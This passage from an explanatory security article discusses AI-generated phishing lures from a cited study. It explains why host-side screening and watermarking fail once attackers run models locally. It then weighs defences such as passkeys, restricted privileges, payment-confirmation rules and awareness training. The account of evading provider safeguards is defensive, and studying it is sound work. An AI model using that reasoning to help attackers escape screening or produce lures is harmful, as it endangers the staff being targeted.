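Watermarks, hidden tags and request screening depend on the company that makes or hosts the model. Czybik and colleagues generated their personalised lures with models on their own hardware, so no host could screen the requests or watermark the emails. They also used GPT-4o, a hosted model, to write fictional examples for training a local model. OpenAI could in principle have noticed those requests, but it could not have noticed the 4,010 emails later generated locally.

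Hidden tagging is the only one of the three that could work on a local model, because the tag is part of the model itself. The maker would have to add it before release, though, and nobody can recall the untagged models people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep using those, and the Braunschweig results show that even small ones write lures that work.

### Limiting the harm after a click

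Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on damage the most reliable protection, since some people will always click. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so an attacker can't open Ines's account with her password alone. A code from her phone is weaker protection than a security key or passkey, because an attacker can use a fake page to collect the code too. A security key or passkey works only on the site where she registered it, so a look-alike page can't collect anything usable from it.

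Restricted privileges limit what an attacker can reach from one account. If Ines can edit the fern catalogue but not the payroll, someone who signs in as her can't edit the payroll either. Dividing the network into separate parts makes it harder to move from her computer to others, and opening attachments in an isolated environment confines any malware. None of these measures stops a lure that persuades someone to make a payment, so an organisation also needs a payment rule, such as requiring a second person to confirm new bank details by phone.

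Organisations could also publish less about their staff. Czybik and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary personal details, but acknowledge that universities and public bodies often have to publish names, roles and addresses. The benefit is uncertain, since in their experiment the people with the longest profiles clicked least.

### Does awareness training work?

Czybik and colleagues report that some studies of training find a clear benefit and others very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest tests, a randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for a lure did less than two percentage points better on later lures than those who received none. Having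 recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

One likely reason is that most people spent very little time on the training pages. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as organisations usually deliver it than about what a good teacher could achieve with an attentive class. But the usual kind of training is mostly what employees will get in an organisation with thousands of busy staff.

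Suppose a lure reaches 1,000 people and 100 of them would normally give away their passwords. Lowering that rate by two percentage points would still leave the attacker with 80 passwords. If all 1,000 people had to sign in with security keys, the attacker could not open any of their accounts with those passwords alone.
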